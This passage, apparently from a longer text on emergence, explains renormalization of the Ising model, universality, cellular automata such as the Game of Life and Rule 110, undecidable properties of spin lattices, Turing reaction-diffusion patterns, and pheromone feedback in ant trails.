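Choosing L so that L^y t = 1 gives ξ(t) = t^(−1/y) ξ(1). This is a power law with ν = 1/y, and it follows from the change of scale alone. In three dimensions ν is about 0.63, so blocks two spins wide multiply t by about 3.

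The argument also applies to fluids because the Ising magnet is mathematically equivalent to a simple model of a fluid, as T. D. Lee and C. N. Yang showed in 1952. An up spin corresponds to a site with a molecule, and a down spin to an empty site.

### The chain, worked exactly

Kadanoff assumed that the block spins interact in much the same way as the original spins. In the one-dimensional Ising chain this can be checked exactly, by summing out every second spin instead of forming blocks. Let K = J/kT, which is large when the coupling is strong or the temperature low. For three neighbouring spins, the probability is proportional to

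e^(K s₂(s₁ + s₃)).

Summing out s₂ means adding the values of this expression for s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1. The total is e^(2K) + e^(−2K), or 2 cosh 2K, if s₁ and s₃ agree, and 2 if they disagree. The remaining spins therefore form another Ising chain with a new coupling K′. In a chain with coupling K′, agreement between two neighbours has e^(2K′) times the weight of disagreement, so e^(2K′) = cosh 2K. This is the same as

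tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

For K = 1, tanh K is 0.762 and its square is 0.580, which gives K′ = 0.66. The next four steps give 0.35, 0.11, 0.013 and 0.00016. The spins left after five steps were 32 places apart in the original chain and are practically independent of one another.

Since tanh K is below 1 for every finite K, repeated squaring brings it towards zero, so the chain never orders above absolute zero. The energy of its boundaries also implied this. Even at K = 10, the correlation length is finite, at about 240 million spins. The calculation also supports Norton's point about finite systems, since it turns a ring of 64 spins into a ring of 32.

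### Fixed points

A fixed point is a set of couplings that the procedure leaves unchanged. The chain has one at K = 0, where every spin is random, and another at K = ∞, which corresponds to perfect order at absolute zero. The procedure moves any finite K, however large, towards 0.

The square lattice is harder because each spin has four neighbours. Summing out a spin gives 2 cosh[K(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)], which takes three values, depending on whether the neighbours add up to 0, ±2 or ±4. No single coupling between pairs of neighbours can reproduce all three, so new couplings appear between more distant spins and among groups of four. Further steps produce still more.

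Kenneth Wilson's method, published in 1971, follows all the possible couplings together. It represents each magnet as a point in a space with one axis for every coupling, and each change of scale moves the magnet to another point. In two or three dimensions there is a further fixed point, between complete disorder and complete order. A magnet exactly at its critical temperature moves towards this point. A slightly hotter one passes close to it, then moves towards disorder, while a slightly colder one moves towards order. The exponents depend only on how quickly nearby points move away from the fixed point, so all systems that arrive at the same fixed point have the same exponents, even if their original couplings differ.

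Quantities that grow as the scale increases are called relevant, and those that shrink are called irrelevant. The three-dimensional Ising fixed point has two relevant quantities, the distance from the critical temperature and the magnetic field. Doubling the scale multiplies the first by about 3 and the second by about 5.6. The shape of the lattice and the couplings between second neighbours are irrelevant, and so is a real fluid's lack of the magnet's exact symmetry between up and down. The irrelevant quantity that shrinks most slowly falls to about 56% of its previous value with each doubling, and to 0.3% of its original value after ten. Most early experiments on fluids were too far from Tc for such quantities to have faded, which explains the exponent of 0.35. Irrelevant details still affect Tc, which is about 304 K for carbon dioxide and 103 K for Rb₂CoF₄.

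The most precise exponents now come from a calculation that involves no lattice and no molecules. In *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024) used the conformal bootstrap, a method that rules out exponents that violate the consistency conditions for a scale-invariant theory. They found ν = 0.62997097 ± 0.00000012, while simulations of lattice models give 0.62998 ± 0.00005. The agreement is strong evidence that the details of the lattice do not affect the exponent.

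An older method, which Wilson helped develop, writes the exponents as a series in 4 − d, where d is the number of dimensions. In *Seven- and eight-loop critical exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model*, Shapoval, Honchar and colleagues (2026) extended it using recently computed terms and found a slight but systematic disagreement with the bootstrap. They link the disagreement to the slow convergence of the series, so it casts doubt on the method's accuracy rather than on universality.

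### Protected behaviour

Robert Laughlin and David Pines made a broader argument in "The Theory of Everything" (2000), named after the quantum mechanics of electrons and nuclei. This theory governs ordinary matter, but nobody could solve its equations accurately for more than about ten particles. Yet some properties of large samples are exact. In the quantum Hall effect, a thin layer of electrons at low temperature in a strong magnetic field has a sideways resistance of 25,813 ohms divided by a whole number, even if the sample is irregular and contains impurities. Laughlin and Pines called a state of matter like this a quantum protectorate, meaning that its behaviour at low energy follows only from a higher organising principle. For superconductors, the principle is broken symmetry.

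Experiments that measure only protected behaviour reveal very little about the underlying particles, because many different sets of particles would give the same result.

Laughlin and Pines also held that nobody can deduce these exact results from the microscopic laws, but their examples do not establish this. In the Ising chain, the loss of detail follows from how the spins interact, and a few lines of algebra are enough to derive it. The examples support the weaker claim that calculating from the details of a particular sample is unnecessary, since samples with other details behave the same way.

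### Which parameters matter

Insensitivity to detail is much more common than the special cases of critical points and quantum protectorates. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) measured it using Fisher information, which indicates how easily an observer could tell apart two models whose parameters differ slightly.

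In one simple model, particles hop along a line. Seven parameters give the probabilities of staying put and of hopping one, two or three sites in either direction. After one step, all seven are equally easy to measure from the particles' positions. After several steps, some combinations of the parameters matter far more than others. The most important is the rate at which particles appear or disappear, followed by their average drift and then by how fast they spread out. The remaining combinations affect only the finer shape of the distribution and become increasingly hard to detect.

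Two hopping rules show how this happens. Under the first, a particle always hops one site, left or right with equal probability. Under the second, it stays put three-quarters of the time and otherwise hops two sites, with left and right again equally likely. The rules are easy to tell apart after one step, but after 10,000 steps both produce almost the same bell curve of positions, with a standard deviation of 100 sites.

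Machta and colleagues then simulated an Ising magnet of 64 by 64 spins at its critical temperature, with 13 parameters for the field and the couplings between nearby spins. They left the magnet unchanged but observed fewer and fewer of its spins, first half, then a quarter, and so on. The parameter combinations that correspond to the field and the distance from the critical temperature remained about as easy to measure, while the others became harder to measure. These two are the relevant quantities in renormalization. When every spin was visible, the others had not yet formed a hierarchy of importance, so the insensitivity to them comes from observing the magnet coarsely.

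Here many sets of parameters lead to nearly the same large-scale behaviour, whereas coarse-graining in the two-box model replaced many microstates with one macrostate. *Invariance before structure* (2026) calls the former parameter-space compression and the latter state-space compression. According to the paper, parameter-space compression is why artificial neural networks with different designs and starting points tend to develop similar internal representations.

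Machta and colleagues found similar hierarchies in models of radioactive decay, a neural network and signalling inside cells. Measuring some combinations of parameters would take about 10 billion times as much data as measuring the most important one. This helps explain how scientists can make good predictions from models whose parameters they know poorly. It also supports McKenzie's view that each level of nature can be described to some extent without reference to the others. Someone who knows only that a new fluid has short-range forces and an ordinary critical point can predict its exponents, though not its critical temperature.

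### Where detail persists

Renormalization works well when the scale of the observations is much larger than that of the components. Machta and colleagues acknowledge that many sciences have no such clear separation, so models in those fields cannot be simplified in the same systematic way. These models often show the hierarchy of parameters too, but researchers find it by calculating it for each model and have no general derivation. The hierarchy also depends on the experiment, and may not appear in one designed to measure the parameters one at a time.

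A single detail can matter a great deal even where most have little effect. In sickle-cell disease, a change to one amino acid in one of haemoglobin's chains makes the molecules stick together, which deforms red blood cells and can block blood vessels throughout the body. Averaging over the protein's amino acids would hide the change that causes the disease.

Glasses are difficult for another reason. When a liquid cools fast enough to avoid crystallising, its molecules slow down until they can no longer rearrange in the time available. The resulting solid depends on its history, and slower cooling usually makes it denser. In experiments published in 1963, André Kovacs brought a polymer glass to a temperature at which its volume already equalled the equilibrium value. A sample in equilibrium would have kept the same volume, but this one expanded and then shrank back. Temperature, pressure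 and volume were therefore not enough to predict what the glass would do next, so as a macrostate they fail Carroll and Parola's test. Physicists have not agreed on a fixed point for the glass transition comparable to the Ising fixed point for magnets and fluids, so they have no general way to tell which molecular details they can ignore.

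## Fixed local rules that compute

A cellular automaton is a lattice of cells, each in one of a finite number of states. At each time step, all the cells update simultaneously by the same rule, which determines a cell's new state only from its present state and those of the cells around it. In some cellular automata, changing one cell can change the pattern over an ever-growing region, whereas a magnet's large-scale behaviour near a critical point barely depends on the details of its parts. John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam introduced cellular automata in the 1940s as a possible way to simulate self-reproduction. The best-known rules are fixed ones that people wrote by hand or picked from a numbered list, though researchers have since evolved and trained others.

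### Gliders and logic gates

John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. Its rule depends on how many of a cell's eight neighbours are alive:

- A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

A glider goes through these stages:

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
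. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

In the first step, the top cell and the leftmost cell of the bottom row die because each has only one live neighbour. Two dead cells, one above the left end of the bottom row and one below its middle, come alive because each has exactly three live neighbours. Each later step also removes two cells and adds two. After two steps the glider is a mirror image of its original shape, and after four it returns to that shape, one cell further down and one further right.

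When a glider moves, no cell moves, since the rule only turns cells on and off. Carroll and Parola count the glider as one large-scale object even though its cells keep changing. Its motion depends on interaction between cells, because a cell that ignored its neighbours could never pass anything on.

A glider can carry a signal. Bill Gosper found a pattern, called a glider gun, that sends out a new glider every 30 steps. In a stream with this spacing, a glider can stand for 1 and a gap for 0. Two gliders that meet at right angles with the right timing destroy each other, and this is enough to build logic gates. To make a NOT gate, we aim a gun's unbroken stream across an input stream A. Wherever A has a glider, both gliders vanish, and wherever A has a gap, the gun's glider gets through, so the gun's stream now carries NOT A. If this stream then crosses a second input stream B, a glider in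 B survives only where NOT A has a gap, which is where A has a glider. B's stream then carries A AND B.

These two gates are enough to build any logic circuit. Other collisions push a small stationary block nearer or further away, and its distance can store a number of any size. Logic and unlimited memory make the Game of Life universal, meaning a suitable starting pattern can carry out any computation a computer can.

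### Wolfram's classes and Rule 110

The simplest interesting automata are rows of cells with two states, 0 and 1, in which each cell responds only to its two nearest neighbours. A cell and its neighbours have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Stephen Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight results as a binary number. Rule 110 is 01101110:

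| Left, centre and right now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre at the next step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata* (1984), Wolfram presented evidence that all one-dimensional automata fall into four classes and suggested that the fourth was probably universal.

| Class | Behaviour from a typical start | Example |
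|---|---|---|
| 1 | The row reaches a steady state | Rule 128 |
| 2 | Periodic or nested patterns form | Rule 154 |
| 3 | The pattern looks random | Rule 30 |
| 4 | Small structures travel and collide on a regular background | Rule 110 |

According to Israeli and Goldenfeld in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, people assign rules to classes largely by eye, with no agreed procedure. Christopher Langton instead looked for a control parameter, and chose the fraction of entries in a rule's table that do not lead to the resting state. He found class 4 behaviour in a narrow range between simple and random-looking rules, and proposed that computation happens at this "edge of chaos". Later work criticised the idea. The fraction is a poor guide at least among the 256 rules, since it is one half for both Rule 30, which looks random, and Rule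 204, under which no cell ever changes.

Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 is universal. Matthew Cook proved it while working as Wolfram's assistant and published the proof in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* in 2004. The proof is a chain of translations that starts from a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a finite program and an unlimited tape for memory. Cook translates the machine into a tag system, which repeatedly removes a fixed number of symbols from the front of a string and uses the first symbol removed to determine which symbols to add to the end.

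The next translation is into a cyclic tag system, which has a tape of Ys and Ns and a list of strings. At each step, the system deletes the first symbol on the tape and takes the next string in the list, returning to the start of the list after the last one. It adds that string to the end of the tape only if the deleted symbol is Y. If the list is YN and N, and the tape starts as Y, the tape becomes YN, then NN, then N, then empty.

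Rule 110 also has gliders, and the last translation turns the cyclic tag system into groups of them. The middle of the starting row holds the tape. A repeating pattern on the right repeatedly supplies the list, and the symbol at the front of the tape either lets the arriving string through or destroys it. A repeating pattern on the left supplies gliders that fix new symbols in place. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) shows how to turn any Turing machine into such a row. The sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears in the row if and only if the machine halts.

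The original translation stored the tape in a form that made it exponentially longer, so the simulation seemed far too slow. In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a translation that takes only polynomial time. The side patterns must still extend forever in both directions. Esolang's *Rule 110* notes that nobody knows whether Rule 110 is universal from a finite starting pattern.

People had expected universality to need complicated rules because practical computers are complicated, according to Wolfram Science's *The Significance of Universality in Rule 110*. But a simple rule would mean little if the hard part of the computation were done in preparing the row and reading off the answer. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) therefore require this translation to be simpler than the computation credited to the automaton. They show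 that Rule 110 meets this standard with a polynomial-time translation, using a later version of the chain that reaches the cyclic tag system through a modified Turing machine instead of Cook's tag system.

Cotler and colleagues also showed that universality does not guarantee self-reproduction, von Neumann's original goal. In an automaton with 29 states per cell, von Neumann had designed a pattern that follows a description of itself to build its offspring and also copies that description into them. Because the pattern is also a universal computer, it was natural to suppose that every universal automaton could support self-reproduction. In Cotler and colleagues' counterexample, small moving computers mark the cells they pass through. A computer halts at once if it comes close to another or reaches a cell marked by another. Each can carry out any computation alone, but they cannot exchange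 information, and no pattern that does anything can multiply without limit. It is unknown whether Rule 110 supports self-reproduction.

### When every step must be run

Universality limits what anyone can predict. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (Tachikawa, 2022) gives the usual proof that no program H can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. If H existed, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If so, D loops forever, and if not, it halts. Given its own text, D would then halt if and only if it does not halt, which is a contradiction. The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. It follows that no algorithm can tell, for every starting row, whether Rule 110 will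 ever produce Cook's 14-digit sequence.

This result concerns an unlimited future. The state of any cell after a million steps can always be computed, and the question is how much work that takes. Simulating every step always works, and Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, calls a process computationally irreducible when no other method is much quicker. This condition is close to the one in Bedau's definition of weak emergence. It is somewhat loose, because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different machines. Israeli and Goldenfeld use undecidability instead.

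Some rules have obvious shortcuts. Under Rule 128, a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1, so after t steps it is 1 only if all 2t + 1 cells around it were 1 at the start. Rule 90 has a less obvious shortcut. It makes a cell 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1, and from a random start it produces a random-looking pattern. But after two steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the cells two places away was 1 at the start, and the same holds with 4, 8, 16 or any higher power of two in place of two. A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so seven jumps replace a million steps, and the cell's final value depends only on whether an odd number of 128 particular starting cells were 1.

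Random-looking behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a rule is irreducible. Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible. But when Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote, they knew of a proof for only one of the 256 rules, Rule 110.

### Predictable summaries

Physicists rarely want to know the state of every component, so Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether the 256 rules become easier to predict at a coarser scale. They grouped cells into blocks of N and replaced each block with one cell, using a mapping that gives several block patterns the same state. The mapping succeeds if some other automaton describes the blocks exactly, with each of its steps matching N steps of the original. This is the test Carroll and Parola later used to define emergence, without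 any allowance for approximation.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found successful mappings for 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four classes. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, plus the rules obtained from them by mirroring, exchanging 0 and 1, or both. They suspect that larger blocks would work for these too, but did not have the computing power to check.

Rule 146 is their best example of a complicated rule with a simple summary. It belongs to class 3 and makes a cell 1 when the cell and its neighbours are 111, 100 or 001. If each block of three cells counts as 1 when all three are 1, and as 0 otherwise, the blocks follow Rule 128 exactly, because three 1s in a row can arise only from five 1s in a row one step earlier. Long stretches of 1s therefore shrink steadily from both ends, however disordered the cells around them are. Changing a few cells outside these stretches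 can alter the detailed pattern over an ever-growing region without changing the value of any block.

Rule 184 is a crude model of traffic in which each 1 is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of cells gives an automaton with three states, which roughly correspond to empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams.

A successful mapping does not always make prediction easier, so the total of 240 is less impressive than it sounds. Rule 110 has many mappings that merge block patterns whose differences do not affect the long-term behaviour. With blocks of 12 cells, these remove 1,131 of the 4,096 patterns, but the resulting automaton is still as complex as Rule 110. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found mappings that make Rule 110 predictable, but these are trivial. For example, one maps the block 01010 to 1 and every other block to 0. Rule 110 can never produce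 the sequence 01010, so the coarse row is all 0s after one step.

Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge this and offer a better case, a 14-state universal automaton designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. The design leaves some entries in the rule table open. If these entries tell a cell to keep its state, pairs of cells can be mapped to a four-state automaton in which nothing ever changes. This simpler automaton is predictable and represents three kinds of lasting structure, but it leaves out everything else, including the activity that makes the original universal.

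Successful mappings are also far more common than chance would suggest. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the 256 rules have a coarse version with two states, compared with only about one in 16 million four-state automata chosen at random. Israeli and Goldenfeld's explanation is that a short program generates the rule for blocks of any size, so that rule is highly structured. From further numerical experiments, they conjecture that almost every automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale. This supports their conclusion that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, but the predictable summary may not be the one somebody wants.

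### A magnetisation that no algorithm can find

In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) constructed systems in which even a quantity as ordinary as the magnetisation is undecidable. They encoded a cellular automaton in an Ising lattice so that the magnetisation depends on the automaton's whole future. The spins take the values 0 and 1. The couplings and fields may vary within a block, but identical blocks repeat across an infinite lattice. The lattice is at absolute zero, so it is in its ground state, the state of lowest energy.

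Spins can carry out logic if the energy is lowest when the answer is right. Take two input spins x and y, an output spin z, and the energy

E = xy − 2(x + y)z + 3z.

The energy E is 0 when z = x AND y, and at least 1 otherwise. Because the lowest energy is the same for all four pairs of inputs, the gate does not favour any of them. Gu and colleagues designed blocks of spins for a complete set of logical operations, including blocks that copy a signal and blocks that let two signals cross. With these blocks, each layer contains the next step of the automaton. A field along one edge fixes the starting row, and the ground state contains the automaton's entire history, with time running across the lattice.

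This alone would not make the magnetisation depend on the automaton, because most spins belong to the machinery. Gu and colleagues therefore replaced the copying blocks with "magnifier" blocks, which also copy their input but have large interiors that are all 0s when the input is 0 and all 1s when it is 1. If magnifiers contain 99% of the spins, the fraction of spins in state 1 differs by at most 0.01 from the fraction of live cells over the automaton's history. In a universal automaton, that fraction can depend on the result of a computation, for instance if one result sets off unlimited growth and another does not. An algorithm that found the magnetisation of every such lattice would therefore answer undecidable questions about computations, so none exists. With other magnifiers, the same result holds for correlations between spins and for the number of ground states.

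It also follows that at least one lattice has a magnetisation that no proof can establish. If every lattice's magnetisation could be proved, a computer could find it by checking every possible proof in turn. Gu and colleagues conclude that a complete theory of microscopic interactions might not explain all natural phenomena, and that scientists may have to take some large-scale facts as axioms, supported by experiment.

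### What the theorem says about real magnets

The theorem applies only to an infinite lattice, because the magnetisation of a finite one can always be computed, if only by trying every arrangement of its spins. Gu and colleagues reply that physicists also rely on infinite systems to understand phase transitions. This works because a large ordinary magnet behaves almost exactly like an infinite one. For the specially built lattices, no general formula can give the size at which a sample's magnetisation comes close to the infinite value. With such a formula, one could solve a finite lattice of that size and so compute what the theorem proves uncomputable. A sample of 10²⁰ spins might end long before the step at which its computation halts, and its magnetisation could then be nothing like the infinite lattice's, so an experimenter could not measure the undecidable quantity.

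Tachikawa answers a similar objection to results about quantum spins by pointing out that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of spins. It therefore means little to say that a computer could in principle handle any finite system, because no actual computer could. This is a good reason not to dismiss finite systems as easy, but it concerns how much computation is needed, while the theorem is about whether any algorithm exists.

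The couplings are also special. Onsager's magnet, which has a single coupling J throughout, belongs to the class that Gu and colleagues consider and has an exact solution. The theorem rules out a single method that works for the whole class, but it doesn't establish whether most individual members can be solved. Gu and colleagues suggest that nobody has solved the three-dimensional Ising model because no solution exists. But a model without an exact formula need not be undecidable, and physicists have calculated this model's exponent ν to about seven digits.

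What an algorithm can decide about a quantum lattice depends on the exact interactions and on the question. The spectral gap is the energy difference between a system's ground state and the states just above it. In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can decide, for every two-dimensional quantum spin system, whether the gap closes as the system grows. Cubitt and Pérez-García later extended this to one dimension with Johannes Bausch and Angelo Lucia. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) adds a term acting on single sites to a one-dimensional family of this kind. The term upsets the finely tuned energies, which makes it decidable whether the gap closes.

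*Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) studies whether one state can minimise every local interaction at once in the same broad class of two-dimensional lattices. An algorithm can always decide this if the number of states per site is fixed, even where the gap is undecidable. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) gives an algorithm whose upper bounds converge on the gap of an infinite system. No algorithm can produce lower bounds that converge on the gap, or compute in general how close the upper bounds are to it.

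An undecidable property can still be fully determined. The couplings and the first row of spins fix the ground state of Gu's lattice completely, just as a program and its input determine whether the program halts. Tachikawa describes a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, they can neither prove nor disprove that the program halts, but it still either halts or runs for ever. No new force or law enters at the large scale in either case. The theorem thus supports Anderson's point about reconstruction, that knowing the basic laws does not provide a general method for working out their consequences, but it does not support Broad's idea of extra laws that connect one level with the next.

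### Listing the macrostates in advance

All these results concern whether the value of a large-scale quantity can be found once the quantity has been specified. The biologist Stuart Kauffman has argued that evolution poses a deeper problem, because new organisms and niches make new variables matter that nobody could have listed beforehand. Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, splits this claim into two questions. One is whether a finite procedure can generate every coarse-graining that might be needed, and the other is whether an algorithm can tell which ones will be needed.

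For a finite deterministic system, the answer to both questions is yes. The number of ways to group its microstates grows quickly, from 15 for four microstates to 115,975 for ten, but it is always finite. The system must also eventually repeat itself, after which no new variable can start to matter. An infinite system has too many groupings for any procedure to generate, though Palessandro notes that most of them have no evident physical meaning.

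To separate the two questions, Palessandro constructs a model in which the full list of useful variables is known. It has an endless row of hidden binary digits that never change, and a display that shows one digit. At each step a controller may copy one of the hidden digits to the display. To predict the display over the next few steps, one needs to know only the digits that the controller will copy in that time. If it copies digits 1, 2, 3 and so on in order, every digit will eventually matter, at a time that is easy to work out. In another version, the controller runs all possible programs a little at a time and copies digit n when it finds that program n, given its own number as input, has halted. Digit n then matters at some point if and only if program n halts. No algorithm can decide this for every n, even though the whole system can be computed up to any chosen time.

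The model proves that complete knowledge of the microstates, the rule and the candidate variables is not always enough to tell which variables will matter. It supports Kauffman's view of evolution more weakly. The controller can reach a digit at any distance, so the model is not a collection of components following local rules, and its undecidability comes from a computer deliberately built into it. The biosphere is also finite. Palessandro accepts that only a practical version of the claim could apply to a finite system, namely that working out the future variables is possible in principle but would take more time, memory or energy than anyone has.

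## Feedback and thresholds: patterns, ant trails and bees choosing a home

Cells in an embryo and ants on a trail follow their rules less reliably than a cellular automaton, which usually makes no errors. Their randomness matters because some local rules amplify small chance differences into large structures. This amplification is positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change. The copying balls and the magnet also have positive feedback, but in them one state takes over nearly everywhere. A pattern of many separate spots also needs negative feedback, which limits the growth.

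### Turing's two chemicals

Alan Turing asked how an early embryo, which is nearly a perfect ball, loses its symmetry when molecules that only react and diffuse should preserve it. Turing (1952), in *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, answered that no embryo is exactly symmetrical, and that small irregularities will grow if the uniform state is unstable. Magnets lose their symmetry in much the same way, although Ball (2015), in *Forging patterns and making waves from biology to geology*, notes that Turing may not have known this.

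Turing's simplest example has two identical cells containing two substances, X and Y. Reactions in each cell produce X at the rate 5X − 6Y + 1 and Y at the rate 6X − 7Y + 1, so X promotes both substances and Y suppresses both. Nothing changes when both concentrations are 1. Between the cells, X flows at a rate of 0.5 for each unit of difference in concentration, and Y at a rate of 4.5. Suppose that chance gives the first cell slightly more of both:

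| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration in the first cell | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Concentration in the second cell | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Net production in the first cell | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Flow from the first cell to the second | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Net gain of the first cell | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The first cell started with an excess of 0.06 in X and 0.02 in Y, and each excess grows at twice its own size per unit of time, so the difference between the cells doubles about every 0.35 units. The disturbance would eventually die out if the cells exchanged nothing, or if X and Y diffused equally fast, at any speed. Diffusion normally evens out differences, but here it increases them because Y leaves the first cell much faster than X does.

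Alfred Gierer and Hans Meinhardt found a more intuitive version in 1972, and according to Ball they learned of Turing's paper only when a referee pointed it out. An activator speeds up its own production and that of an inhibitor, which suppresses the activator. Where the activator happens to be abundant, it makes more of itself, forming a peak. The inhibitor made there spreads away quickly, which weakens its effect on the peak and prevents other peaks from forming nearby.

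To state the condition in general, let f and g be the rates at which reactions produce the activator u and the inhibitor v. Write f_u for the change in f when u rises slightly, and similarly for f_v, g_u and g_v. The uniform state must be stable when diffusion is absent, which requires

f_u + g_v < 0 and f_u g_v − f_v g_u > 0.

Let d be the inhibitor's rate of diffusion divided by the activator's. In a large tissue, diffusion makes the uniform state unstable if

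d f_u + g_v > 2√[d(f_u g_v − f_v g_u)].

The inhibitor must control the activator in a well-stirred mixture, but must spread so much faster than the activator that it loses control over short distances. For Turing's reactions, the condition becomes 5d − 7 > 2√d, which holds when d is above 1.96. The ratio d is therefore a control parameter with a threshold, and Turing's example, with d = 9, is above it.

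The spacing of the peaks depends on the rates of reaction and diffusion, so a larger tissue tends to get more peaks rather than bigger ones. Turing studied a ring of cells, which must hold a whole number of waves. Krause, Gaffney and colleagues (2021), in *Modern perspectives on near-equilibrium analysis of Turing systems*, point out that this kind of calculation covers only the start of the process. When the inhibitor spreads very much faster than the activator, many spacings grow at once and compete, and the calculation cannot predict which will prevail.

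### Stripes with other causes

Chemists first produced a Turing pattern in 1990, when a group in Bordeaux let reagents diffuse into a strip of gel from opposite sides and saw a band of stationary spots. A year later, experimenters switched a similar mixture between spots and stripes by changing the concentrations.

Animal patterns are harder to interpret, because different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Fruit fly embryos develop stripes of protein that look like Turing patterns, but they come from a series of smooth chemical gradients, each of which turns genes on above some concentration. Zebrafish stripes do involve activation and longer-range inhibition between two types of pigment cell, but the cells affect each other through direct contact and need no diffusing chemical. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, list Turing patterns among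 their examples of emergence and hold that a large-scale pattern is never enough by itself to support a claim of emergence.

Interventions give better evidence. Mutant mice that make too much of the proteins thought to inhibit hair follicles grow follicles in the patterns that an activator–inhibitor model predicts. Drugs that suppress proteins involved in forming digits change the number or spacing of the digits in predictable ways. But many proteins take part in both processes, and Ball considers it an open question how far two-substance models can describe either process.

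The mechanism can also work without chemicals. *Messor sancta* ants carry their dead around and are more likely to drop a corpse on a large pile than on a small one. Large piles therefore grow and leave the ground around them bare, so new piles are less likely to form there. In a round dish, the ants build piles at intervals around the edge, much like the peaks on Turing's ring.

### Ants on a forked bridge

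The corpse piles are also an example of stigmergy, which is coordination through traces that components leave in their surroundings. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term to explain how termites build. Termites first drop soil pellets at random. Once enough pellets lie in one place, they stimulate other termites to add more, and pillars rise. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues (1997) explain that this works only with enough termites. The pellets carry a pheromone, a chemical signal that attracts other termites, and in a small group it evaporates before the next one arrives. Termites in a larger group behave the same way, but they reach the pellets before the pheromone evaporates, so pillars form.

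Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues studied the same kind of feedback in Argentine ants, which lay pheromone as they walk and tend to follow it. They connected a nest to food by a bridge that split into two equal branches. The ants used both at first, but within about half an hour most of the traffic was on one branch. If A ants have already used one branch and B the other, the next ant takes the first branch with probability

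P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / [(k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ].

The number k sets how much marking it takes to influence the ants, and n sets how strongly they favour the more heavily marked branch. Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella (1999), in *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization*, report that simulations match the experiments when k is about 20 and n about 2. If the first ten ants all happen to take the same branch, then A = 10 and B = 0. The next ant follows them with probability 30²/(30² + 20²) = 900/1,300, or 0.69, compared with 0.60 if n were 1.

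The rule also has a threshold. Suppose m ants have crossed and a fraction ½ + x of them took branch A. If x is small, the next ant takes A with probability of about

½ + nmx/(2k + m).

The imbalance grows if nm > 2k + m, or equivalently, for n greater than 1, if m > 2k/(n − 1). For k = 20 and n = 2, this threshold is 40 ants. Below it, ants divide between the branches more evenly than earlier ants did, so small imbalances tend to fade. Above it, they favour the busier branch more strongly than earlier ants did, and the colony settles on one branch. If n is 1, the imbalance never grows, however many ants cross.

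It was natural to conclude that each ant responds disproportionately to pheromone, but Deneubourg's rule describes the traffic on a whole bridge and not how an ant steers. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, filmed ants exploring an empty arena and estimated the pheromone at each point from the number of ants that had passed it. From some 600,000 tracking events, they found that an ant's average turn was proportional to

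(L − R)/(L + R),

where L and R are the amounts of pheromone just ahead on its left and right. The average turn was about 35° when all the pheromone was on one side. An ant with three times as much on its left as on its right therefore turns left by about 17°, whether the trail is faint or strong.

This response is proportional, yet simulated ants that followed it still came to favour one branch, with about 70% using it. Perna and colleagues explain this by the random errors in an ant's path. As the ant approaches the fork, its slight bias towards the stronger trail adds up in proportion to the number of steps, while its errors partly cancel and add up only as the square root of that number. A small difference in pheromone can therefore have a disproportionate effect on which branch the ant takes. The exponent of 2 can thus result from the combination of ant, noise and bridge, and need not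 describe anything inside the ant. The simulations don't reproduce the original experiments exactly, since ants on a narrow bridge also respond to its edges.

### Short cuts and traps

Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, gave colonies two branches of different lengths. Most colonies came to prefer the shorter branch, although no ant had compared the two. Ants that take the short branch both ways return to the nest first, so they have marked it twice while other ants are still on the long one. This early lead is usually larger than the random differences that decide between equal branches.

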